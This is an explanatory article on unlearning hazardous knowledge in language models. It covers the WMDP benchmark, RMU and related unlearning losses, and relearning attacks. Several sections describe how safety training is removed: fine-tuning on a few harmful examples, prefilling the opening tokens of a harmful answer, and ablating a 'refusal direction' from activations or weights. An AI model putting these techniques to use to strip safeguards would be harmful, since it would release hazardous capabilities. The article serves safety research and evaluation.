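# Unlearning hazardous knowledge in language models, and the relearning attacks that bring it back

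## Why researchers began to remove knowledge instead of training refusals

Machine unlearning means changing a trained model so that it no longer has some chosen knowledge or ability, without training a new model from scratch. In AI safety the target is usually hazardous knowledge, which would help someone build biological, chemical or cyber weapons. Large language models absorb some of this knowledge from their training text. The standard safeguard leaves it in the model and trains the model to refuse dangerous questions. Since 2024 a number of researchers have tried to remove the knowledge instead. Many of them use the WMDP benchmark, a set of test questions, and RMU, an unlearning method, which appeared together in 2024. Others then found that a little further training, called a relearning attack, often brings the knowledge back.

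### How a model comes to refuse

A language model is a mathematical function that takes in a text and gives a probability for each possible next token, which is a word or a piece of one. The function depends on billions of stored numbers, called weights, which stay the same while people use the model. As the model processes a text, each layer computes intermediate values called activations, which change with the text.

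To train a model, a developer starts with random weights, runs some text through the model, measures how badly it predicted each next token, and shifts all the weights slightly to reduce the error. Each shift is called a gradient step. Pretraining repeats this process over trillions of tokens, most of them from the internet. In *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*, Łucki, Wei and colleagues (2024) call it nearly impossible to discard everything dangerous from a collection of that size.

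A pretrained model does little except continue text. To turn it into an assistant, developers fine-tune it, continuing to train it briefly on a much smaller, more selective set of examples. They first train it on good answers to instructions, then reinforce the answers that human raters prefer. This stage includes refusal training, in which developers train the model to decline harmful requests. The training objective depends only on the model's output, so it does not require removing the knowledge stored in pretraining.

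### How easily refusals come off

Users found early on that certain inputs, known as jailbreaks, get a model to answer requests its developers trained it to refuse. In 2023 and 2024, researchers showed that it takes little effort to remove the refusals from the model itself.

Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, fine-tuned two chat models on 10, 50 or 100 harmful requests paired with answers that complied. One was GPT-3.5 Turbo, a closed model that customers could fine-tune through OpenAI's service. The other was Llama-2-7b-Chat, an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download and change. The researchers then gave each model 330 other harmful requests and had GPT-4 score every answer from 1 to 5. Fine-tuning on 10 examples raised the share of answers with the worst score from 1.8% to 88.8% in GPT-3.5 Turbo and from 0.3% to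 50.0% in Llama-2. With 100 examples, the share reached 91.8% and 80.0%. Fine-tuning on 10 examples cost less than $0.20 at OpenAI and took five gradient steps on Llama-2. OpenAI's screening of customers' training data flagged none of the examples.

Fine-tuning on harmless data also raised the rate of harmful responses. Ten conversations with no toxic content, written to teach the model an obedient persona, raised it to as much as 87.3% in GPT-3.5 Turbo and 72.1% in Llama-2. One pass over Alpaca, an ordinary set of instructions and answers, raised it from 5.5% to 31.8% in GPT-3.5 Turbo and from 0.3% to 16.1% in Llama-2, so a customer could do some of the same damage by accident.

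These rates measure the model's willingness to answer, since GPT-4 judged whether answers broke the companies' usage policies, not whether they were correct or useful. Ten examples cannot teach a model the subject matter of 330 requests in eleven categories, so nearly everything the model produced afterwards must have come from pretraining.

*Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda and colleagues, 2024) found that refusal training mainly changes the opening words of a reply. Llama-2-7B-Chat began its replies to 96.1% of the harmful test requests with "I cannot" or "I apologize". The researchers then forced the pretrained version, which had never been trained to refuse, to open its replies with a refusal phrase. The most effective phrase cut harmful answers from 68.6% to 2.1%, and from 85.4% to 1.0% in Google's pretrained Gemma 7B. A model can therefore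 look safe even if training changes little beyond the first few tokens of its replies. To check whether this was true of real chat models, the researchers compared the chat and pretrained models' probabilities at each token of a set of harmful answers. The probabilities differed greatly at the start and little afterwards.

A line of probability theory makes the weakness plain. The chance that a model gives a harmful answer h to a request x is the chance of its first token times the chance of everything after it:

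P(h | x) = P(h₁ | x) × P(rest of h | x, h₁)

Refusal training can make a harmful answer unlikely just by making its first token unlikely, even if the model would almost certainly continue harmfully after that token. Anything that gets the model past the first token can then bring out the harmful answer. When researchers supplied the first five tokens of a harmful answer, Llama-2-7B-Chat continued harmfully in 42.1% of cases, and with forty tokens it did so in 57.0%. Fine-tuning on a hundred harmful examples changed the model's predictions for the opening tokens most, and the rate of harmful answers rose from 1.5% to 22.4% after two gradient steps, 76.4% after four and 87.9% after six.

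The same team tried to repair the model by training it further on 256 examples in which a harmful answer begins and then breaks off into a refusal. The forty-token attack's success rate dropped from 57.0% to 4.5%. Deliberately harmful fine-tuning still worked on the repaired model, though less well in several cases.

Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, looked at the activations instead of the output. The activations at any point in a model form a long list of numbers, which one can treat as a point in a space of many dimensions, and researchers have often found that a concept corresponds to a direction in that space. The team took thirteen open chat models with between 1.8 and 72 billion parameters, ran 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions through each, and subtracted the average activation for the harmless group from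 the average for the harmful one. The difference is a vector r. They computed it at several places in the model and kept the version that worked best on separate instructions. Writing r̂ for r scaled to length one, they could erase the direction from any activation x:

x′ = x − (r̂ · x) r̂

With the direction gone, the models largely stopped refusing a test set of a hundred harmful instructions. When the researchers added r to the activations instead, the models refused harmless requests, including one about the health benefits of yoga. Removing the direction hardly changed most other abilities. Llama-3 70B scored 79.8% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, against 79.9% before. Accuracy did fall on TruthfulQA, a test of resistance to popular falsehoods, by between 1.0 and 3.5 points in the largest model of each family. The researchers could also make the change permanent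 by editing the weights, using less than $5 of computing for a 70-billion-parameter model and no examples of harmful answers. On a standard jailbreak test, 22.6% of attacks on the edited Llama-2 7B succeeded with Meta's default safety instructions in place. Without those instructions, which anyone who has the weights can leave out, 79.9% succeeded.

These findings broadly hold for newer models, with some corrections. *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (2026) reports a refusal direction in Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B that behaves as expected when experimenters add or remove it. The claim that there is only one such direction has held up less well. According to *Minionese* (2026), Wollschläger and colleagues found families of directions in 2025 that can each control refusal, and Zhao and colleagues found the same year that a model represents the harmfulness of a request separately from the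 decision to refuse it. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) compares eleven kinds of refusal and finds a different direction for each, although steering along any of them produced much the same trade-off between proper and needless refusals.

The shallowness has persisted too, at least under standard training. In tests for *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026), a newer training procedure suppressed unsafe tokens about three times as strongly over the whole response as a common preference-training method did, and the advantage lasted well past the opening. In the experiments in *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025), inserting the marker that opens the model's turn into the middle of a harmful answer produced activations from which the harm could be clearly detected, and more clearly the longer the answer had run. Ordinary refusal training leaves this signal unused.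 So researchers are making refusals deeper. However, the direct repetition of the 2024 result used models of about eight billion parameters, and Arditi and colleagues had warned that the result might not extend to proprietary models or to later and larger ones.

### The argument for removal

Li, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *The WMDP Benchmark*, drew a conclusion from this state of affairs that set the direction for the field. In steps, their reasoning is this:

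1. People can bypass a model's refusals.
2. When they do, the hazardous knowledge is still there to use.
3. A model that lacks the knowledge cannot give it away, even to someone who has jailbroken it.
4. Developers should therefore take the knowledge out before they offer the model to the public.

The experiments above give ample evidence that refusals can be removed. Their evidence that the knowledge remains afterward is less direct, because their scores measure compliance with requests in general rather than knowledge of a subject such as virology.

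Removing dangerous knowledge from a model may not stop the model from disclosing it, for two reasons. First, an attacker may reintroduce the knowledge by fine-tuning. Li and colleagues raise this objection to data filtering, which removes dangerous material from the training text before pretraining, but it applies equally to unlearning. However, an attacker who must already have the dangerous documents gains less from the model. Second, a capable model might work out some of the missing material from the general science it keeps. Qi and colleagues made a similar point in 2023, warning that a model with carefully pruned pretraining data may still generalise to harmful behaviour.

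Removal also has a drawback that refusal does not. Much of the knowledge that helps attackers also helps defenders, especially in cybersecurity, and removing it from a model takes it away from both. Li and colleagues propose that a company serve the unlearned model to the public and keep the complete one for approved users such as security professionals and virologists.

The case for removing knowledge also assumes that some available method does remove it, and this is the assumption in dispute. If a method only stops a model from showing the knowledge, the unlearned model is in much the same position as one trained to refuse, and the argument gives no reason to prefer it. Most of the research that followed the WMDP paper bears on this assumption.

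### Unlearning before the safety argument

Unlearning research began with personal data rather than weapons. In 2014 the European Union's highest court ruled that people have a "right to be forgotten" by search engines, and by that October Google had taken down more than 170,000 links to comply, according to Lehigh Engineering's *New cybersecurity thinking, and a few well-placed calculations*. But deleting a record does not undo any influence it has already had on a trained model. In 2015 Cao and Yang's *Towards Making Systems Forget with Machine Unlearning* set out this problem and gave reasons beyond privacy to solve it. For example, if an attacker has slipped false examples into the training data of an intrusion detection system, the system has to forget them before it is secure again.

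*Machine Unlearning*, by Bourtoule, Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2019), defines unlearning strictly. Training the same way on the same data can yield different models, because the order of the data and the starting weights vary, so the definition compares distributions of models. Unlearning succeeds when models trained with a person's record and then made to unlearn it have the same distribution as models trained without it. Retraining from scratch without the record meets this standard but takes a lot of compute. The paper's faster alternative splits the training data among many separate models that vote on each answer, so a deletion request requires retraining only one of them. It was 4.63 times as fast as full retraining on a simple task and 1.36 times as fast on a harder one, where accuracy also suffered. A 2024 survey with the same main title calls such methods exact unlearning and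 contrasts them with approximate unlearning, which alters the weights of the finished model. Work on large language models is almost entirely approximate, since nobody wants to repeat a pretraining run for each request.

Unlearning has different goals in privacy and safety work. For privacy, the model should end up as if it had never seen a particular set of records, though even after successful unlearning it may still state a fact from them that other records reveal. For safety, the model should lose an ability regardless of which texts it came from, and no one has a list of every text that contributed. Researchers therefore use a forget set of texts that represent what the model should lose and a retain set of texts that represent what it should keep. The forget set is the entire target in privacy work but only a sample in safety work, where a method has to generalise from it to the rest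 of the subject. Safety researchers still take one standard of comparison from privacy work, the oracle model, which is trained from scratch without the unwanted material.

The first widely known attempt on a large language model was *Who's Harry Potter?* (Eldan and Russinovich, 2023), which tried to make Llama-2 7B forget J. K. Rowling's novels. Penalising the model for predicting the books correctly works badly, they explain, because the model would also unlearn ordinary English phrases such as "my name is". They instead estimated what a model that had never been trained on the books would predict at each point. To do this, they trained a copy of the model further on the books and compared the two models' predictions to find words peculiar to the novels. They also used a dictionary, compiled with help from GPT-4, that gave generic substitutes for about 1,500 names and expressions. They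 then fine-tuned the original model towards the generic predictions, which took about one GPU-hour, compared with more than 184,000 for pretraining. The model's score for familiarity with the books fell from 0.290 to 0.007, while its accuracy on HellaSwag, a test of common sense, fell only from 0.577 to 0.557.

Eldan and Russinovich found a few leaks, such as "Hogwarts" in a list of fictional schools, and cautioned that their tests might miss knowledge that a determined adversary could extract. They released the model so that others could try. *Rethinking LLM Memorization through the Lens of Adversarial Compression* (2024) reports that the model correctly explained who Harry Potter, Dumbledore and Snape are when simply asked in Russian. *The Boy Who Survived* (2024), another reply, describes the removal in its subtitle as "harder than reported". The Russian answers contain only information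 found in an encyclopaedia, and Eldan and Russinovich had already conceded leaks at that level. But their English-language tests had not shown that changing the language would be enough to elicit this information.

### Suppression, removal and the attacker

That episode shows the distinction central to the dispute, between suppressing knowledge and removing it. Suppression, which some papers call obfuscation, leaves the knowledge in the weights but keeps it out of the model's answers, while removal means that nobody can recover it from the weights. The two look the same when the model is asked ordinary questions. The evidence for removal consists of failed attempts to recover the knowledge, and one successful attempt is enough to refute it, provided that the attempt did not bring the knowledge in from outside.

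Łucki and colleagues consider unlearning to have failed if any method can recover significant accuracy on the hazardous questions, either without changing the weights or by fine-tuning on data that has little or nothing to do with the hazardous subject. If training on unrelated text brings the answers back, they must still have been in the weights. Recovery after fine-tuning on the hazardous texts themselves is weaker evidence, because the model may be learning the material afresh. But if a model recovers a whole field after training on a handful of passages, it almost certainly did not learn the field from them.

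Whether suppression is good enough in practice depends on who is attacking. Some attackers can only send prompts, which limits them to jailbreaks, and the provider can monitor their prompts and close their accounts. Others can fine-tune a closed model through the provider's service, as Qi and colleagues did with GPT-3.5 Turbo in 2023. These customers never see the weights, and the provider can inspect their data and control the training procedure. When Qi and colleagues penalised large changes to the first five tokens of the model's responses during fine-tuning, the success rate of an attack using harmful examples on Llama-2-7B-Chat fell from 88.9% to 4.6%.

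An attacker who has the weights faces no such controls. Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model, and a thief could steal those of a closed one. The attacker can then fine-tune on any data, edit the activations as Arditi and colleagues did, and keep trying for as long as patience and computing power allow, with no provider to notice. Suppression protects against this attacker only as long as it takes a lot of work to undo.

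Li and colleagues proposed unlearning for closed models, to defend against attackers who send prompts or fine-tune through a provider. Łucki and colleagues instead gave their attacker access to the weights. They acknowledge the mismatch but argue that researchers need this access to test whether the knowledge has been removed, and that the spread of powerful open-weight models makes such an attacker realistic. Such an attack can show that knowledge remains in the unlearned model, but not how well the same model would resist attacks through a provider's service.

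## How the WMDP benchmark measures hazardous knowledge

To tell whether unlearning has worked, researchers need to measure how much hazardous knowledge a model has. Before 2024 there was no public benchmark for this. AI companies and governments ran private tests that each covered only a few specific dangers. In March 2024 the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, released the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy benchmark, or WMDP. Its partners were Scale AI, which prepares data for AI developers; SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit; and researchers from more than a dozen universities. The questions cost over $200,000 to develop.

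The first release of WMDP had 4,157 multiple-choice questions, and early copies of the paper may still give that total. The version that Li and colleagues presented at ICML, a machine-learning conference, in July 2024 has 3,668: 1,273 on biology, 1,987 on cybersecurity and 408 on chemistry.

### Choosing what to ask

A public test of weapons knowledge could teach people about weapons. To avoid this, Li and colleagues sorted knowledge into three levels of hazard. Green is general knowledge that a model should keep, such as the function of mitochondria or the fact that ransomware is a type of malware. Red is knowledge that someone could use directly in an attack, such as a recipe for a pathogen. Yellow is between them and includes expert-level virology and the reverse engineering of software. Every WMDP question tests yellow knowledge. Li and colleagues expect a model without yellow knowledge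 to lack most red knowledge as well, which would let researchers measure and remove red knowledge without writing it down.

A yellow question can relate to red knowledge in one of three ways. It may ask about a precursor. Research on making existing pathogens more dangerous comes before the creation of new ones, so a model that has unlearned the first should also have lost much of the second. It may ask about closely related knowledge, as the chemistry questions do. On topics where the danger varies a lot from one question to the next, the experts wrote questions close to the boundary of what they considered too sensitive. Or it may ask about a component. A cyberweapon needs a payload, a trigger and a way to spread, and the cybersecurity experts wrote separate questions about such components, choosing those with mainly offensive uses. They mostly left out defensive knowledge, such as safety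 procedures, because a model that had unlearned it would be less useful to legitimate users.

To choose topics, the experts first wrote a threat model for each field, describing the steps an attacker has to take and where an AI model might help. In biology, an attacker chooses an agent, designs, builds and tests it, learns from the results, and releases it. The authors concentrated on agents that could cause a pandemic, and they withheld further questions about release because they judged them too informative. In cybersecurity, an attacker gathers information about a target, finds a weakness and writes code to exploit it, launches the attack, and then keeps control of the machine without being noticed. In chemistry, the steps run from obtaining materials to deploying the weapon.

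The questions are spread unevenly across these steps. More than 1,200 of the cybersecurity questions concern finding weaknesses and writing exploits, which often takes an attacker the most skill, and only 20 concern gathering information. Many of the 1,200 ask the model to interpret code or network traffic, which depends more on general ability than on knowing dangerous facts. The largest chemistry category, with 127 questions, covers general knowledge about the substances involved.

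At least two experts from different organisations checked every question for quality. The team immediately dropped any question that an expert flagged as sensitive. For biology and chemistry, which caused most of the concern, two more experts judged whether each question was sensitive. Outside lawyers also helped the team assess the benchmark against American export controls, which restrict the spread of technical information about weapons.

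### Reading a score

WMDP uses the same procedure as MMLU. The tester gives the model a question, its four options and the word "Answer:", without any worked examples, and looks at the probabilities that the model assigns to the next token. Whichever of the four letters has the highest probability counts as the answer, even if the model would have been more likely to write something else. For a question q:

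answer(q) = the letter k in {A, B, C, D} for which P(k | q) is largest

The score is the percentage of questions for which this letter is correct, so guessing gives about 25%. The model never writes a reply and so cannot refuse, which makes the score a more direct measure of knowledge than the compliance rates in the fine-tuning experiments on refusal. When testers let models respond freely, refusals can interfere with the measurement. For example, in *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026), a developer's risk assessment of a model called CWM, the open-weight model gpt-oss-120b refused 0.6% of the biology questions and 1.7% of the chemistry questions.

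When the benchmark came out, GPT-4 scored 82.2% on biology, 55.3% on cybersecurity and 64.7% on chemistry. Zephyr-7B, a small open-weight model, scored 63.7%, 44.0% and 45.8%, and unlearning with RMU cut its biology score to 31.2%. The number of questions limits the precision of these scores. A model that guessed at random would score between about 22.6% and 27.4% on biology in 95% of attempts, and between about 21% and 29% on chemistry. Zephyr's 31.2% on biology is therefore low, but still slightly above the range expected from guessing.

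Li and colleagues argue that a model with a low score probably lacks the knowledge needed to help an attacker, but that a model with a high score is not necessarily dangerous, since it may be unable to combine what it knows into the steps needed to make a weapon. A common objection is that attackers lack materials and equipment more than knowledge. Li and colleagues reply that automation and outsourcing may make equipment easier to get, and that some kinds of knowledge help people get around such obstacles. They add that knowing about a more dangerous agent raises the expected damage even if the obstacles remain.

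A low score is reasonable evidence that an unaltered model lacks hazardous knowledge. It is much weaker evidence for an unlearned model, because unlearning may have suppressed the knowledge without removing it.

### The 122 withheld questions

WMDP works as a proxy only if scores on yellow questions track scores on red ones. Its developers tested this for biology using 122 questions they had removed as too sensitive to publish. Zephyr-7B's accuracy on these private questions was similar to its accuracy on the public ones, both before and after RMU. So unlearning with a public forget set also lowered scores on the more sensitive questions.

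This evidence is useful but limited, because the check covers only one model, one unlearning method and one field. With 122 questions, the margin of error is about plus or minus eight points, and outsiders cannot repeat the test. The private questions were also written through the same process as the public ones, so any habit of the writers that gave answers away would have raised both scores. Elsewhere in the paper, Li and colleagues cite this result as showing that models with lower WMDP scores are less capable of malicious use, which an experiment on answering questions cannot establish.

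The benchmark is also easier for an unlearning method than a real case would be. The method is not allowed to use the questions, but the forget set for biology includes the scientific papers that the experts used to write them. A developer trying to remove dangerous biological knowledge from a model would have no such guide to what an attacker might ask.

### Answering without the question

The question writers often gave answers away by making the correct option the longest. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2026), in *Deep Ignorance*, found that always choosing the longest option scores 46% on the biology questions. They also gave three open-weight models the four options without the question. Llama 3.3 70B scored 54.7%, Llama 4 Scout 51.4% and OLMo 2 32B 50.1%. Llama 3.3 is unlikely to have memorised the answers, because its training data reportedly end in December 2023, before the benchmark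 came out. All three models were right on the same 405 questions, nearly a third of the set. If each had guessed at random, they would all have been right on about 20.

A question that models can answer from its options alone may still be sound, depending on how they do it. *BenchMarker* (2026), which presents a toolkit for finding flaws in multiple-choice tests, gives the example of a question whose options are a soda can, styrofoam plates, motor oil and medicine. A model might choose the soda can because it is the only drink, which takes no relevant knowledge. But it might also infer from what the other three have in common that the question is about recycling, and choose the soda can for the right reason. The toolkit therefore marks a question as flawed only if models can answer it from the options but guess the question wrong. O'Brien's team did not draw this distinction, so some of the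 405 may be sound questions that a well-informed model can reconstruct from their options.

The team built two stricter sets from the biology questions. The first, Robust MCQA, has the 868 questions that remain after removing the 405. The second, Verified Cloze, has 1,076 questions and never shows the model the options together. The tester gives the question alone, measures how probable the model finds each of the four answers as a continuation, and adjusts for length, because a longer text is almost always less probable than a shorter one:

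score(a) = log P(a | q) / length of a

The highest-scoring answer counts as the model's choice. To make this set, the team removed 197 questions that make sense only if all the options are visible, such as those that include "All of the above."

An ordinary 6.9-billion-parameter model that the team had trained scored 52.8% on the full biology set and 73.3% on the 405 questions with shortcuts. It scored lower on the stricter sets, with about 43% on Robust MCQA and about 36% on Verified Cloze.

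These results also suggest that a model without the hazardous knowledge should still score above the 25% expected from random guessing. Models that O'Brien and colleagues pretrained without the hazardous material scored about 40% on the full set, probably through shortcuts along with some remaining knowledge. Zephyr-7B after RMU scored 31.2%, well below the score from always choosing the longest option. A model that had lost only its virology knowledge should still be able to exploit the options, so a score that low suggests that RMU also disrupts how the model processes these questions. The models differ in size and training, so the comparison is suggestive at best, but a score near 25% is still weaker evidence of missing knowledge than it appears.

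### From answering questions to laboratory work

Even a sound test of a model's knowledge may be a poor guide to what a person could do with the model's help. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, ran a randomised trial with 153 people who had little or no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. They assigned 77 to use AI models and the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants had 39 four-hour sessions to complete five laboratory tasks, which together model reverse genetics, the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence. Reverse genetics is also a category of questions in WMDP. The participants worked with a harmless virus. Staff told them what to produce but not how, and the people who assessed the samples did not know which group had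 made them. The AI group had the leading models of the time from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the safety classifiers that would normally block some requests.

Only four people in the AI group (5.2%) and five in the internet group (6.6%) completed all three core tasks, which were growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. In the AI group, 68.8% succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55.3% in the internet group, and they succeeded about six days sooner. The difference in success rates narrowly missed statistical significance (P = 0.059). More of the AI group also reached 21 of the 22 intermediate steps tracked. A pooled analysis of all five tasks, added after the main results, estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely. The 95% interval ran from 0.74 to 2.62, so the data are consistent with anything from a small harm to a more than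 twofold benefit.

The trial cannot rule out a real effect on the core tasks. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it, but the tasks proved far harder. With so few successes, they had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The models gave participants usable step-by-step instructions for growing cells, but often produced wrong DNA sequences for the assembly task. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model. The researchers suggest that a novice may not recognise a wrong answer or know what to ask next, and that questions written by experts do not test for this.

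The researchers had picked the models for their scores on other biology tests, some more demanding than WMDP, but those scores did not carry over to lab work. This supports the WMDP paper's caution about high scores. It is weaker evidence on whether removing knowledge is worthwhile, because the trial did not include an unlearned model and beginners are not the only possible attackers. The models are also more than a year old, and the researchers warn against treating the trial's results as an estimate of the worst case.

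### WMDP in 2026

Developers and researchers still use WMDP to compare how much hazardous knowledge models have and to test unlearning. *Code World Model Preparedness Report* gives CWM's scores as 78.1% on biology and 64.6% on chemistry, and presents them as evidence that CWM is no more hazardous than similar open models. Llama 4 Maverick scored 86.4% and 76.5%, and gpt-oss-120b scored 86.3% and 73.3%. Both of these models have passed GPT-4's 2024 scores. Their biology scores differ by much less than the margin of error of nearly two points, so the biology questions now do little to separate the strongest models.

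Chemistry appears more often in such risk reports than in work on unlearning. Li and colleagues unlearned only biology and cybersecurity because they doubted that the benefit of removing chemistry would outweigh the damage to general ability. WMDP is practical for unlearning research because ordinary models already know much of the material, so researchers don't have to teach it to them first, as they do with TOFU, an unlearning benchmark made of invented facts. *ICCU* (2026), whose method relies on refusal rules in the model's context, describes WMDP as testing whether a model can be "prevented from disclosing" dangerous information. Suppressing the knowledge without removing it would be enough to meet this looser aim.

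Several tests harder than WMDP now exist. Four of its authors helped build the Virology Capabilities Test (2025), which includes images as well as text. LAB-Bench (2024) covers practical biology research, and Hong and colleagues also used ProtocolQA, a test about laboratory protocols, to choose their models. They say that the Virology Capabilities Test and LAB-Bench still cover factual knowledge and short tasks in a digital setting, and that neither examines how people use a model over weeks of work.

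Some developers therefore combine several kinds of evidence. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives a WMDP chemistry score but notes that the score does not test whether the model would help someone in conversation or apply its knowledge to a multi-step task. The developers add tests in which the model acts as an agent, tests of refusal, and a trial of how much it helps human users. They conclude from this evidence that the model adds nothing material to biological-weapons capability beyond what open-weight models already offer. Such a conclusion depends on the baseline and does not establish how much hazardous knowledge the open-weight models contain.

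## How RMU and other unlearning methods work, and what they first showed

WMDP measures how much hazardous knowledge a model shows. To lower the model's score, most unlearning methods fine-tune it to perform worse on the forget set while trying to keep its performance on the retain set the same.

### A forget loss and a retain loss

Developers express the aim of training as a loss, a number that each gradient step makes slightly smaller. Unlearning usually adds two of them together:

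L = L_forget + α · L_retain

L_forget falls as the model loses what it should forget, and L_retain rises if the model gets worse at everything else. The researcher chooses α, the weight on the retain loss. If α is too low, the model loses general ability, and if it is too high, the model keeps the unwanted knowledge. *Causal Routing for Unlearning* (2026) still describes combining these two losses as the typical approach.

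Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *A Closer Look at Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models*, list two common retain losses. One is the ordinary prediction error on the retain set, as in pretraining. The other uses the KL divergence to penalise the model for departing from the original model's predictions. The KL divergence is zero when both models give every token the same probability and grows as their predictions differ more.

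Unlearning methods differ mostly in the forget loss. One simple method trains the model to answer "I don't know" to questions about the forget set. This is close to refusal training, so it has the same weakness. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Negative Preference Optimization*, also found that such models tended to answer "I don't know" to common-sense questions. Four other kinds of forget loss do not teach the model a stock reply.

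### Raising the error on the forget set

Pretraining lowers the prediction error −log P(y | x), where x is a text so far and y is its continuation. Gradient ascent does the reverse on the forget set. It uses the forget loss

L_forget = log P(y | x)

averaged over the forget set. This loss falls as the true continuations become less probable. The idea is that reversing the training on these texts will undo its effect. Gradient difference is the same method with the ordinary prediction error on the retain set added as a retain loss.

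The loss in gradient ascent has no lower limit. Reducing a continuation's probability from 1 to one in a thousand lowers the loss by 6.9, and reducing it further to one in a million lowers the loss by another 6.9. Training therefore keeps lowering the probability of continuations the model would already almost never produce, and the changes build up in weights that ordinary language also depends on. Zhang and colleagues call the result catastrophic collapse.

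Zhang and colleagues demonstrated it on TOFU, the benchmark of invented facts, which has 200 fictitious authors and 20 questions about each. They fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-chat on all the authors and then tried to make it forget 1%, 5% or 10% of them. Because the facts enter the model only through fine-tuning, a copy fine-tuned without the unwanted authors is an easy substitute for an oracle model. The researchers counted forgetting as meaningful if a statistical test could not distinguish the unlearned model's results from this copy's (p > 0.05).

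When the target was 1% of the authors, gradient ascent and gradient difference both came closest to the oracle's behaviour at the sixth gradient step and then deteriorated sharply. When the target was 5% or 10%, neither method passed the test at any point. The best point to stop training varied from case to case with no clear pattern. In an example from Yuan and colleagues, a model that had undergone gradient difference correctly placed the Eiffel Tower in Paris and then repeated the word "work" over and over.

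### Negative preference optimization

Zhang and colleagues designed negative preference optimization, or NPO, to prevent this collapse. They started from a common way of training assistants, in which each example pairs a preferred answer with a rejected one. NPO treats every text in the forget set as a rejected answer and has no preferred ones. If P₀ is the probability that the original model gave to a continuation, the forget loss is

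L_forget = (2/β) · log(1 + (P(y | x) / P₀(y | x))^β)

where β is a positive number that the researcher sets. As P approaches zero, this loss approaches zero and stops, so there is a limit to what training can gain. Each gradient step is the same as in gradient ascent but multiplied by a weight:

w = 2P^β / (P^β + P₀^β)

At the start, P equals P₀, so w is 1 and NPO behaves like gradient ascent. With β = 1, w falls to about 0.18 when a continuation is a tenth as probable as it was, and to about 0.02 when it is a hundredth as probable. Texts that the model has already unlearned therefore have little effect on its parameters. As β goes to zero, NPO approaches gradient ascent.

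For a simple two-way classifier, Zhang and colleagues proved that the weights' distance from their starting point grows linearly with the number of steps under gradient ascent, but only logarithmically under NPO. The proof does not cover language models, but the TOFU experiments fit it. When the target was 10% of the authors, NPO with a retain loss was the only method that passed the test and kept most of the model's general ability. With a larger α, it also passed when the target was 50% or 90%.

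Raising α from 0 to 2 improved both forgetting and general ability, but raising it further made forgetting worse. Zhang and colleagues suspect that the initial improvement in forgetting occurs because the retain loss preserves the usual sentence patterns, so the model gives fluent answers with the wrong facts, as the oracle does.

The test compares how two models behave on questions about the forgotten authors. It includes no attempt to recover the facts from the weights, and Zhang and colleagues left adversarial prompts to future work.

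### Pushing predictions towards uniform guessing

Gradient ascent lowers the probability of the right token but does not control which other tokens become more probable. Suppose a model chooses among four tokens and gives the right one a probability of 0.97 and the others 0.01 each. Gradient ascent could leave it with 0.97 on a wrong token, so it would be just as certain as before. *Maximizing Local Entropy Where It Matters* (2026) identifies this as a basic limitation of the method.

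The MaxEnt approach, which Yuan and colleagues proposed for language models, gives the model a definite target. At each position in a forget text, training pushes the model to consider every token in its vocabulary equally likely. The measure is entropy, which is highest when the probabilities are all equal:

H(p) = −Σ p(v) log p(v)

The sum runs over all V tokens in the vocabulary, and the maximum is log V. The forget loss can therefore be

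L_forget = log V − H(p)

averaged over the positions, which is zero when the model's prediction is uniform.

Yuan and colleagues chose a uniform prediction as the target partly because they doubted that an oracle model, one that has never seen the material to be forgotten, was a good one. Nobody can predict how a large model would answer without having seen that material. In their TOFU experiments, the substitute oracle had never seen the forgotten authors but answered questions about them anyway, and GPT-4o judged 74% of the answers to be hallucinations. A uniform prediction is the same target for any forget set and does not require an oracle.

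MaxEnt is also more stable than gradient ascent, because entropy has a maximum. *Constrained Entropic Unlearning* (2025) gives this as a reason to prefer it, since maximising the prediction error directly often makes the gradients explode. Researchers disagree about what should happen near the maximum. *Constrained Entropic Unlearning* proposes a variant that keeps pushing even when predictions are almost uniform, and argues that this helps training converge sooner. According to *BLADE* (2026), continued pushing needlessly disturbs parts of the model that other abilities share, so its loss is zero for any token whose entropy has reached a chosen fraction of the maximum. *Maximizing Local Entropy Where It Matters* limits the disturbance differently, by evening out only the probabilities that were highest in the original model.

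Gradient ascent, NPO and MaxEnt all set targets for the model's predictions on every token of a forget text. Their effect may therefore be less shallow than that of refusal training, which mostly changes the opening of a reply. But training can reach the same loss by erasing a fact or by only stopping the model from using it.

### RMU

Li and colleagues designed Representation Misdirection for Unlearning, or RMU, to work on the activations instead. The method needs two copies of the model. One stays frozen, and the other is the copy that training updates. Before training, the researcher picks a layer ℓ and a scale c and draws a random direction u, a vector of length one that stays fixed throughout. The forget loss is the squared distance between the updated model's activations at layer ℓ and the vector c·u:

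L_forget = ‖M_updated(x_f) − c·u‖²

Here x_f is text from the forget set, and M stands for the activations at layer ℓ. The loss is an average over the tokens of the forget texts. The retain loss is the squared distance between the two models' activations on a retain text x_r:

L_retain = ‖M_updated(x_r) − M_frozen(x_r)‖²

The full loss is L = L_forget + α·L_retain, as before.

Suppose layer ℓ produced only two numbers for each token instead of thousands. Let u = (0.6, 0.8) and c = 10, so the target is (6, 8). If a token in a forget text has the activation (3, 1), the forget loss is (3 − 6)² + (1 − 8)² = 9 + 49 = 58. A gradient step that moved the activation to (4, 3) would halve the loss to 29. If the same step shifted the activation of a retain text by a distance of 0.5 from its original position, the retain loss would be 0.5² = 0.25, which adds 25 to the total when α = 100. This would cancel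 most of the reduction in forget loss, so training favours changes that affect hazardous text and leave other text alone.

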